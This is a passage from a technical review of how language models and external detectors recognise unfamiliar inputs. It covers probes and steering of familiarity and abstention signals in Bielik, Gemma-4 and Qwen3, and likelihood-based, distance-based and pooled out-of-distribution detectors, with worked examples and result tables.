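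The best evidence that training data matters comes from comparing two PLLuM models with the models they were built from. After further training on Polish text, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 for the model based on Mistral NeMo 12B and from 0.19 to 0.36 for the one based on Llama 3.1 8B. The architecture and tokens stayed the same, but PLLuM's developers also tuned the models to follow instructions, which could account for part of the change.

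The correlations in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are low even though their probes could identify invented names. Success on invented names is therefore weak evidence that a signal measures degrees of exposure. The correlations may also be low because most of these Polish names were obscure to both model families, leaving little variation to detect. Qwen3 14B answered correctly only 16% of the time even about the most popular tenth of names, whereas Bielik 11B's accuracy rose from 6% for the least popular tenth to 68% for the most popular.

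Page views are an imperfect substitute for exposure because they cover a recent year, whereas the models trained on older text. Brzezinka also notes that the twelve models come from only four families, and models in the same family share much of their training data.

The language of the question made little difference. When Brzezinka replaced the Polish wording with English but kept the names, probes trained in one language retained 96 to 101% of their AUROC in the other. These tests covered only Bielik and Gemma-4 and used the same names as in training. On new names, Bielik's probes retained 98 to 100%, but Gemma-4's retained only 74 to 93%.

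### Turning abstention up and down

In the second experiment, Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the four families' largest models that ever abstained. The experiment used the names of 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka averaged the activations for the well-known names, subtracted the average for the other two groups, and used the difference as the "familiar" direction.

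Without steering, the model abstained on 24% of the well-known athletes and 73% of the obscure or non-existent ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the abstention rate for well-known athletes to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered the rate for the others to 0%, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them instead. The rates changed steadily with the strength of the steering.

These added vectors were much smaller than those in Ferrando and colleagues' experiment. The vector that eliminated abstention was about 13% as long as the activations, and the one that made the model abstain every time was about 39% as long. But Brzezinka added them at every token, including those the model was generating. Random vectors of the same length never made the model abstain and often turned its output into nonsense.

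The unsteered model abstained on 81% of the obscure athletes and 64% of the invented ones. With 42 names in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model abstained more often when the athlete did not exist. This fits the evidence from *PhantomBench* that models treat invented and rare names alike.

The size of the effect may differ for other names, because Brzezinka calculated the direction from the same athletes used to test it and tested only athletes. In another part of the study, Gemma-4-12B abstained in more than half of its answers about real people but only 3% of those about cities, so how often it abstains depends partly on the type of question.

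### What steering leaves open

Successful steering proves that a direction can affect the answer, but the direction may not represent familiarity. Steering might just be making the model more likely to begin its reply with an apology.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports a similar effect in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. Steering the model along any one of three directions, which were 50 to 81 degrees apart, made it begin to abstain in most cases where it had invented an answer. Only about a third of the replies became full abstentions, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Kazei got the same proportion by forcing the opening words without steering.

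Pushing the opposite way turned most abstentions into wrong answers but left the correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls whether the model begins by declining to answer, rather than the knowledge behind the answer.

Brzezinka's results are harder to explain this way. Gemma-4-12B had a separate direction for abstaining, in a later layer and almost at right angles to the familiarity direction. Pushing away from the abstention direction reduced abstention on unfamiliar names from 73% to 36%, but pushing towards it had no effect on well-known ones. The familiarity direction therefore did more than trigger an opening phrase. However, Brzezinka notes that the experiment does not establish that the model's own familiarity signal leads it to abstain when nobody intervenes.

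### An internal signal that the answer ignores

In many models, a familiarity signal has little or no effect on the reply. Srinivas and colleagues tested this in Pythia. They replaced the subjects of real facts with invented names from similar backgrounds, then searched the Pile, Pythia's training text, for a sample of both kinds of name. Depending on the kind of fact, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times and the median invented name 0 to 2 times.

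In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the probes distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.90. But the models still gave specific answers about both. A cautious answer about an Australian cyclist's birthplace would have been more general, such as "Australia" or "a region in his country". Given a choice between a correct general answer and a wrong specific one, the larger models tended to choose the specific one.

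Pythia's developers never tuned it to abstain, so this gap is not surprising, but chat models can show it too. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Brzezinka's earlier study, reports that Bielik models said "I don't know" twice in 2,520 answers, although their activations separated well-known names from invented ones almost perfectly.

### Frequency, facts or spelling?

A model's internal signal of familiarity could reflect how often a name appeared in training, whether the model can recall facts about it, or whether the name looks normal. These usually go together, since famous people have recognisable names and many recorded facts.

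Some evidence suggests that frequency explains the difference. Brzezinka's probe scores followed popularity, and Merullo and colleagues found that the way a model represents facts depends on how often they appeared in its training text. But in Bielik 11B and Qwen3 14B, the probe scores still helped predict wrong answers after Brzezinka had accounted for page views and entity type, so popularity is not the whole explanation.

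Ferrando and colleagues label an entity as known only if the model can recall at least two facts about it, which suggests that their features track recallable facts. The features could still be tracking how often a name appears in the training text, since frequency would produce much the same labels. To separate the two, researchers would need names that appear equally often but with different amounts of information, such as one person named in thousands of attendance lists and another named in thousands of lines of biography.

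Recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact, as the Karpathy example illustrates. Ferrando and colleagues found a different feature, in the earlier chat model Gemma 2B, that was better suited to predicting errors. They measured it after the model had read the whole question, just before the answer, and it separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on statements that something was undisclosed or still under investigation.

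A model can recognise a name and recall information about it, yet still give a false answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether that knowledge is correct. Later detectors also assess the answer. The one in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), for instance, classifies each name in a long reply as supported or hallucinated.

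Spelling explains part of the signal, but probably not all of it. "Michael Joordan" looks misspelled, but "Turquoise Submarine" contains only ordinary words. The features also responded to songs released after the cut-off, even though people had chosen those titles for real songs. In Brzezinka's study, a classifier given only the letters of each name reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the probes on the largest model in each family.

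Ferrando and colleagues also considered whether their features only measure how predictable each token is, since the last part of a famous name is easy to predict from the first. On ordinary web text, they found correlations of at most 0.067 between the features and the token's probability, which they called negligible. This test is weaker than it looks because the "known" feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on only 0.6% of tokens. Even if those had been the most predictable tokens, the correlation could hardly have exceeded about 0.1. A more direct test would compare known and unknown names whose tokens are equally predictable.

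### From names to other kinds of novelty

A signal that responds to new names may not respond to a new field, task or event. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the signal they found may be specific to how models recall facts. They selected features that responded to names, and these features were active on between 0.2 and 2.6% of the tokens in ordinary text. The experiments did not test whether the features would respond to a board game whose unfamiliar rules are described entirely in common words.

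Questions about recent events could produce the wrong signal. If a famous actor died after the training cut-off, a question about the death would still contain a familiar name. In a model that works like Claude 3.5 Haiku, the name would tend to suppress the default of declining to answer, even though the model lacked the relevant fact. No one has yet tested this directly.

A model may also abstain on questions about recent events because of the dates they mention. Kazei gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts from before its cut-off. It got about two-thirds of the obscure ones wrong but abstained on none of them. All 147 of its abstentions were on questions about events after the cut-off, and nearly all of those questions named a year. A probe trained to predict abstention could therefore learn a great deal from the date alone, so Kazei compared each probe with classifiers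 given only the question and its category. On the questions that a model either answered wrongly or declined, the probe predicted which it would do more accurately than the best of these classifiers, by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance variation.

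## How do external detectors spot unfamiliar inputs, and where do they fail?

A familiarity signal inside a model is of little use if the model answers anyway. An external detector scores the input separately, so the surrounding software can act on the score whatever the model writes. Most detectors score how probable an input is or how far it lies from familiar examples.

Detection is harder when the unfamiliar inputs resemble the reference set. For a bank's assistant that handles only transfers, a question about the first American in space is far-OOD. "What is in my bank accounts?" is near-OOD, because it is also about banking but the assistant can't handle it. Near-OOD inputs are probably also more common, since a bank's customers mostly ask about banking.

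### Scoring a text by its likelihood

The simplest score is the likelihood that a language model assigns to the whole text:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The detector computes a text's likelihood by multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and flags texts whose likelihood is low. For example, a text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a likelihood of 0.01.

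Every extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1, so long texts score lower than short ones. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a likelihood of about 0.001, a tenth of the three-token text's, even though the ten tokens are easier to predict on average.

This effect can reverse a ranking. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used posts from online discussion groups as the reference set and sentences from film reviews as the unfamiliar texts. With Llama 2 7B, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008, which means that almost every film-review sentence scored as more familiar than almost every post. The likely reason is that the posts are much longer than single sentences. When the unfamiliar texts were full-length film reviews, the AUROC was 0.755.

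Perplexity removes most of the effect of length by averaging over tokens:

perplexity = p(x)^(−1/n)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. The three-token text has a perplexity of 4.6 and the ten-token text a perplexity of 2, so the ten-token text now correctly looks more familiar.

### Text that is too predictable

Text can also be very predictable and still be unlike anything in the training data, most clearly when it repeats itself. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, fed a language model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens became more probable, and the probabilities kept rising until they levelled off. This happened even with sentences made of randomly chosen words. Yet only 0.02% of the sentences in Wikitext-103, the model's training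 corpus, were immediate repetitions.

Highly repetitive text has low perplexity, so a detector that flags only high perplexity would accept a page of repeated nonsense. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses perplexity under GPT-2 to check synthetic text for both repetition and noise. In that study, ordinary web text scores 25.4, highly repetitive text scores far lower, and text close to noise scores far higher.

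*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model can predict some sufficiently long sequence accurately and confidently, then another sequence exists that has very low perplexity but that the model predicts wrongly. The proof does not show how often people would type such a sequence.

Researchers first noticed the problem in models that generate images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things such as frogs, horses and trucks, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model needed an average of 3.46 bits per dimension to encode new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the model gave the unfamiliar house numbers a higher likelihood than new images of the kind it was trained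 on. Two other types of image model had the same problem. A model trained on house numbers instead did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

The most likely outcome can also be a very strange one. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. But its probability is only about 1 in 38,000, and anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. Each particular sequence with 10 tails is far less likely, but there are about 17 trillion of them, so together they have a probability of 13%.

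In a follow-up, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs that are too likely as well as those that are too unlikely. An input counts as typical if

| average of −ln p − H | ≤ ε

Here H is the average value of −ln p on familiar data, and ε is a tolerance set using familiar examples held back from training. For the coin, H is 0.325 nats per flip. A run of 100 heads averages 0.105, a difference of 0.22, so a test with a tolerance of 0.1 would flag the run. The test caught several cases that plain likelihood had missed, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied greatly between models. It also cannot detect unfamiliar inputs whose likelihoods match those of familiar ones.

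### Comparing a tuned model with its base model

Another remedy is to compare two models. If a developer has tuned a base model on a narrow set of texts, the tuned model should find similar texts much more likely than the base model does. Zhang and colleagues use the ratio of the two likelihoods:

S(x) = p_base(x) ÷ p_tuned(x)

A high ratio of the base model's likelihood to the tuned model's marks the text as unfamiliar. Suppose a long transfer request has a log-likelihood of −60 under the base model and −40 under the tuned one, while a short question about space has −25 and −30. The logarithm of the ratio is −20 for the transfer request and +5 for the space question, so the ratio correctly ranks the space question as less familiar. The tuned model's likelihood alone would rank them the other way, because longer texts tend to have lower likelihoods. Length affects the ratio much less because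 both models score the same text.

The ratio also has a theoretical basis in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that the best way to decide which of two known distributions produced an input is to compare its likelihood under each. Nobody knows the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it with the base model, which represents human language in general. Using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are random strings, which is a poor description of what people type.

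The ratio reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the far-OOD test where likelihood alone had scored 0.008. An earlier distance-based method had also reached 1.000 on that test, so the ratio did not improve on the best earlier score.

Short questions are harder to detect because they contain little text on which the models can differ. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the tuned model answer each question and scored the question and answer together, which improved detection. For example, when asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, MetaMath-7B, a model tuned on mathematics, calculated that 30 of the 50 states is 60%, then that 60% of 50 is 30, and answered 30. Such a strange reply is easier to detect than the question alone.

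The ratio between a text's likelihoods under the tuned and base models is a sensible way to tell whether the text resembles the tuning data. It is poorly suited to finding text unlike anything in pretraining, because it uses the base model to represent all unfamiliar text. If neither model can predict a text well, both likelihoods are very low and their ratio has no clear meaning.

### Measuring distance from familiar examples

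Other detectors turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measure how far it lies from the embeddings of the reference set. Cosine distance compares the directions of two embeddings, u and v:

cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The cosine distance between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, so the texts are similar. The distance between (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 1, so the directions are unrelated.

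Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the reference embeddings vary in each direction:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the new embedding, μ is the average of the reference embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the reference embeddings have an average of (0, 0) and standard deviations of 10 in the first number and 1 in the second, with no correlation. The point (10, 0) then has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, while (0, 4) has a distance of 4. So (0, 4) is much more unusual, even though it is closer to the average in straight-line distance.

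A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from an input to the closest reference example, or to the k-th closest. If the reference examples lie at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, a new input at 5.5 is exactly at their average, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0. But its nearest neighbour is 4.5 away, so the nearest-neighbour detector can flag that it falls in a gap.

Liu and colleagues tested distance scores on the original LLaMA models, using the activations at a text's last token as its embedding. For the near-OOD tests, they used half the types of banking or travel request as the reference set and treated the rest as unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC for cosine distance before any tuning.

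| Model | Far-OOD, film-review reference | Near-OOD, banking | Near-OOD, travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.990 | 0.891 | 0.887 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.990 | 0.903 | 0.922 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.991 | 0.910 | 0.928 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.990 | 0.956 | 0.976 |

Even the smallest model was nearly perfect on far-OOD inputs. On near-OOD inputs, only the largest did well without tuning. It still accepted 20% of the banking requests that did not belong, with the threshold set to accept 95% of those that did. Tuning on the reference set improved near-OOD detection considerably.

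Liu and colleagues recommend cosine distance, though Mahalanobis distance did about as well before tuning. Scores based on the model's confidence in its chosen label did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.82 on the banking requests. They suggest that distance works well because embeddings from large language models point in many directions, whereas those from older models such as BERT lie in a narrow cone and are all similar.

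Near-OOD inputs are still difficult for newer methods. Shaheen and Mendelson recorded which sparse-autoencoder features tend to follow one another from layer to layer on familiar requests, then scored new requests by how improbable their transitions were. With Gemma 2 models, this method was competitive with the likelihood ratio on three near-OOD datasets. But the 2B model's performance fell sharply on CLINC150, a dataset of 150 narrow request types that was the source of Liu and colleagues' banking requests. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features were too coarse to tell such specific requests apart.

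### What averaging over tokens hides

A text has one embedding per token, so a detector that needs a single embedding often averages them. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging can erase the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. In its toy example, every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages are close to (0, 0), so no detector that relies on distances between averages can separate the two groups.

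AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

pooled embedding = Σ aᵢzᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(β w · zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(β w · zⱼ)

The method learns the direction w from familiar texts, and β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point that way. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the token at (1, 1) in a familiar text gets 98% of the weight, and the pooled embedding is about (0.96, 0.96). In an unfamiliar text, both tokens get equal weight and the result is still (0, 0), so the difference is now easy to measure. AP-OOD learns several such directions and adds up the squared differences from the reference set. With β = 0 and enough directions, it reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

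The main test used PEGASUS, a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. The unfamiliar inputs included articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which are similar to the BBC articles, and posts from Reddit, which are less similar. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

| Detector | CNN/Daily Mail, AUROC | CNN/Daily Mail, missed | Reddit, AUROC | Reddit, missed |
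|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.417 | 78% | 0.826 | 48% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.543 | 99% | 0.945 | 51% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.690 | 92% | 0.986 | 2% |
| AP-OOD | 0.975 | 13% | 0.999 | 0% |

The gain is largest on the other news articles, where the older detectors missed most of the unfamiliar inputs. Missing these inputs can matter. Hofmann and colleagues describe an earlier finding that a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

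The improvement was much smaller for a translation model. Averaged over the test datasets, AP-OOD missed 70% of the unfamiliar inputs, compared with 77% for the best earlier method. Better pooling helps in some cases but does not make near-OOD detection reliable in general.

### Scores that rank inputs backwards

A detector's score can rank inputs the wrong way round even when the embeddings contain the information it needs. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) examined this with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. The detector summarised each text with nine numbers, mostly describing how the model's activations changed from layer to layer, and measured the text's distance from a reference set of normal texts.

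Saghir first checked whether detectors were responding only to message length. One score, adapted from a method for judging generated answers, separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. This fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. Some of the drop may come from the change in sample, because many messages had no counterpart of similar length. Still, the AUROC should have fallen less if the detector had learned to recognise spam.

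Controlling for length did not solve the second problem. On hateful and ordinary tweets of similar length, a classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644 using the nine numbers. Distance from the ordinary tweets, calculated from the same numbers, scored 0.444. A score below 0.5 means the hateful tweets tended to look more normal than the ordinary ones. Results were similar for toxic chatbot conversations, at 0.656 and 0.457.

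The explanation lies in how tightly each group clusters. For any group of inputs,

average squared distance from the reference centre = (distance of the group's centre)² + spread within the group

Suppose the reference centre is 0, two ordinary tweets lie at −3 and 3, and two hateful ones lie at 1 and 2. The hateful tweets' average position is farther from the reference centre (1.5, compared with 0 for the ordinary tweets), but each hateful tweet is closer to it than either ordinary one. Their average squared distance is 2.5, compared with 9 for the ordinary tweets. A distance detector would therefore rank both hateful tweets as more normal than both ordinary ones. The same can happen whenever the unfamiliar inputs are more uniform than the familiar ones.

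Reversing the score is not a general solution, because distance already ranked spam and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules in the right direction. Choosing the direction for each task requires labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs, which the detector was meant to work without. Saghir also tried moving the points so that both groups had the same spread. This raised the AUROC for hateful tweets from 0.444 to 0.545 but lowered it for spam from 0.742 to 0.636.

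Backward rankings also appeared in two later tests, on toxic comments (0.467) and ironic tweets (0.435). In ten other comparisons, five scores were clearly better than chance and none was clearly worse, so the problem affects only some tasks. The largest of the five models tested had 4 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

### Learning what safe requests look like

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a method that uses distance to block harmful requests without training on any. T3 starts with about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions. Three embedding models each convert a new prompt into an embedding. For each embedding, T3 calculates four measures of how it fits among its neighbours, such as how many safe prompts have it among their closest points. T3 then uses a statistical model fitted only to safe prompts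 to test whether the resulting 12 numbers are typical.

The researchers set the threshold to catch 95% of harmful texts and counted how many safe prompts T3 flagged by mistake. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the better of two versions flagged 2.0% of safe prompts. The paper compares this with 75.2% for what it calls the best alternative, a specialised safety model named DuoGuard. But Perspective API, a commercial moderation tool, had a lower rate than DuoGuard in the same results, at 51.7%. On another set of toxic comments, Perspective API did better than T3, with 14.1% against 17.2%.

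T3's results were much weaker on some chatbot requests. In tests with AdvBench, a set of openly harmful instructions, it wrongly flagged at least 15.8% of safe prompts. On XSTest it wrongly flagged at least 81%, probably because the harmful questions in XSTest are worded much like ordinary ones, which makes distance from typical requests a poor way to detect them.

The choice of test data may also exaggerate T3's success. The safe prompts always came from the same collections as the reference set, while the harmful texts came from separate benchmarks. T3 could therefore do well on OffensEval just by distinguishing tweets from instructions. It also detected toxic text in 14 languages with an AUROC of about 0.98, but the safe prompts came from an English corpus, so the test does not show whether T3 would accept a harmless request in German.

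### Can one detector work for every kind of novelty?

There is a mathematical reason not to expect a universal detector. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a conference paper from 2022, call detection learnable if some training method satisfies

expected error of the trained detector − lowest achievable error → 0

as the number of familiar examples grows. This has to hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the detector might face. They prove that it is impossible if the combinations are unrestricted, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. It can remain impossible even when they do not overlap.

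Suppose the bank's assistant has a reference set of 10,000 transfer requests, none of them about standing orders. Standing orders may be a rare part of the assistant's job that the sample missed, or they may be outside its job. The 10,000 examples are consistent with both possibilities, so no calculation based on them alone can show which is true. A detector therefore has to assume something about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

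Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examine which assumptions make detection learnable. They strengthen the negative result by showing that knowing the familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap is not enough, even if the number of examples the detector may use isn't fixed in advance. But detection becomes learnable if a gap of known width separates the two groups. Any input closer to a familiar example than that width must itself be familiar, so a detector can accept those inputs and flag the rest. With enough examples, this detector, which is essentially a nearest-neighbour detector, will make few mistakes. Detection is also learnable without a gap if the groups don't overlap and either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs are spread smoothly enough.

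These results fit the experiments. Far-OOD texts usually leave a clear gap in embedding space, and simple distance-based detectors catch them almost perfectly. Near-OOD texts may leave no gap, and the same detectors miss many of them. The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every case, but a detector can still work well on the inputs a particular system receives.

### Answering a different question

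Li and colleagues object that detectors do not measure what their users want to know, which is whether an input comes from a different distribution. Their cat-and-dog classifier illustrated this for confidence scores. Distance scores have a similar flaw because they only measure whether an input's features are unusual.

In one test, researchers trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the unfamiliar inputs. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because training had never required the classifier to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. In a language test, they trained the language model BART to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96% accurate on familiar data, but a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs also accepted more than 90% of the inputs from two other datasets.

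Likelihood does not answer the right question either. The user wants the probability that an input is unfamiliar, which by Bayes' rule depends on a ratio:

p(x | unfamiliar) ÷ p(x | familiar)

How likely an input is among familiar data does not determine whether it is more likely to be familiar or unfamiliar. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar numbers are drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones from an identical curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers has an AUROC of about 0.86, because it treats large negative numbers as unfamiliar although they are more likely to be familiar. A very poor model that places the familiar numbers far below 0 reaches 0.92, because it treats larger numbers as more unfamiliar. Improving a model of familiar data can therefore make detection worse.

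Adding examples of unfamiliar inputs to the training data helps only if they resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

This criticism applies most strongly to classifiers trained on a few categories. A large language model has learned to predict many kinds of text, so its embeddings capture many more distinctions, and Li and colleagues agree that broader pretraining generally improves detection. But it didn't remove the problem in their image tests, where a classifier using features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data had an AUROC below 0.95 on a near-OOD test, even when given labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar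 inputs. The likelihood-ratio method addresses the criticism more directly because it estimates both halves of the ratio, but its accuracy depends on how well the base model represents the unfamiliar inputs.

### Unfamiliar to the reference set, not to the model

Yang and colleagues describe out-of-distribution detection as identifying inputs that differ from the training distribution, but these experiments used much narrower reference sets. Liu and colleagues treated half the types of banking request as familiar, Zhang and colleagues used discussion-group posts, Hofmann and colleagues used BBC articles, and Saghir used 200 to 250 normal texts per task.

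Most of the unfamiliar texts in these tests came from public datasets, and many of them, or very similar texts, may have been in the models' pretraining data. A detector may even flag inputs that resemble a model's training data and accept inputs that don't. A bank's detector, for example, would flag the question about the first American in space but would probably accept a request to transfer money to a company founded last week, whose name is new to the model.

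A narrow reference set is right for a bank that wants its assistant to stick to banking. Detecting what lies outside a model's whole training experience would require a reference set that represents trillions of tokens of training data, which most developers do not publish. The closest existing tests, membership inference tests, are barely better than chance at recognising a single document that appeared once in a large training corpus.

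### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with the right reference set can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is

0.95 × r ÷ (0.95 × r + 0.05 × (1 − r))

where r is the share of inputs that are novel. The table gives the results for 100,000 inputs.

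| Novel inputs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |

If 1% of inputs are novel, only about one alarm in six is correct. AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common novel inputs are. Benchmarks can also hide the problem because they often contain similar numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

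Lowering the false alarm rate helps more than catching the last few novel inputs. If 1% of inputs are novel and a detector catches them all with a 5% false alarm rate, only 17% of its alarms are correct. If it catches 95% of them with a 1% false alarm rate, 49% are correct. Few of the detectors tested on near-OOD inputs come close to this second level of performance.

Whether one correct alarm in six is good enough depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only triggers a web search or a clarifying question, five unnecessary checks for each useful one may be acceptable. If it blocks the user's request or sends it to a human reviewer, users and staff will soon learn to ignore the detector or work around it.

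## Which is more reliable on the same inputs: the model's word, a probe or an external detector?

Most studies test only one of these methods, on their own inputs, so their scores cannot be compared directly. A few recent experiments have tested two or more methods on the same inputs. In small open models, probes identify invented names far more reliably than the models' own replies do. The evidence for external detectors is weaker. The best self-reports come from commercial models that outsiders cannot probe.

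### A clear internal signal and almost no abstentions

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka asked four Polish Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, about athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category contained 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones like "Roman Lewandowicz", which resembles the name of the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Probes applied to the activations at the end of each question, before the model began its answer, separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in every category and at every model size.

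Yet the same models almost never abstained. Each model answered five times per athlete's name, for a total of 2,520 answers across the models. Two of these were refusals and one was hedged, although two-thirds of the answers were about people who were obscure or did not exist.

The questions asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged the models from abstaining. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma-4-12B received the same questions and abstained in all five answers for 52 of the 84 obscure or invented athletes.

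An AUROC close to 1.00 can mean that the test is too easy, so the controls matter. Invented athletes' names were slightly longer than famous ones, but a classifier given only the number of tokens reached just 0.61 to 0.68. Choosing the best of many layers also raises scores. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and chose the best layer again, 5% of the probes still scored above a threshold of 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model. The real probes scored well above that, and they still averaged about 0.98 to 0.99 when Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half.

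The most useful control compares only real names. Probes separated famous athletes from obscure ones with an AUROC of at least 0.998, so they were not just detecting names that looked made up. But they also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. If the models were equally unfamiliar with both groups and the probes measured only familiarity, this score should have been close to 0.5. Either the invented names still looked a little odd, or the models were slightly familiar with the obscure athletes.

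Not every useful measure of activations needs a trained classifier. Brzezinka also measured how concentrated a layer's activity was:

concentration = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ², where pᵢ = aᵢ² ÷ (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

Here each *a* is the activation of one neuron. If four neurons are equally active, the concentration is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and if only one is active, it is 1. This measure or a similar one based on entropy, whichever did better, scored 0.95 to 1.00 at separating famous from invented names, although choosing the best layer still required labels. In Brzezinka's second study, which included real names at every level of popularity, the same approach scored only 0.66 to 0.75, so the contrast between famous and invented names had made it look more reliable than it is.

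### Familiar names and wrong answers

A probe that recognises familiar names may be of little help in predicting whether the model will answer correctly. In the first study, the probe scored 0.99 for athletes on the smallest Bielik model, but the model didn't answer correctly all five times for any of the 42 famous athletes. The number rose to 2, 10 and 19 in the larger models. In a typical error, a model identified Lewandowski correctly but credited him with a world championship he never won.

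Brzezinka trained probes to predict which famous athletes a model would get wrong, using several definitions of a correct record. In the eight cases with enough correct and incorrect records, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. In three of the eight, the probe did no better than one trained on shuffled labels.

Another way to predict errors is to check whether the model gives the same answer each time. Semantic entropy does this by grouping repeated answers by meaning and measuring how evenly they are spread:

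semantic entropy = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …)

Each *q* is the share of answers in one group. Five answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, while a split of three, one and one gives 0.95. On the Bielik models, semantic entropy scored 0.71 to 0.83 at separating famous from invented athletes, well below the probes, and 0.78 to 0.87 at predicting errors. However, its error test included obscure and invented athletes, whereas the probes were tested on the harder task of finding errors about famous athletes only.

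The second study made the comparison fairer by testing every method on the same 320 names, 240 real and 80 invented. Brzezinka trained each model's probe on other names and compared it with semantic entropy and three detectors that read the model's activations while it writes an answer. The table gives AUROC for the largest model in each family. "Best later check" is whichever of those four methods did best on that model.

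| Model | Invented names, probe | Invented names, best later check | Wrong answers, probe | Wrong answers, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 0.677 | 0.409 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.859 | 0.717 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.903 | 0.601 | 0.722 | 0.782 |

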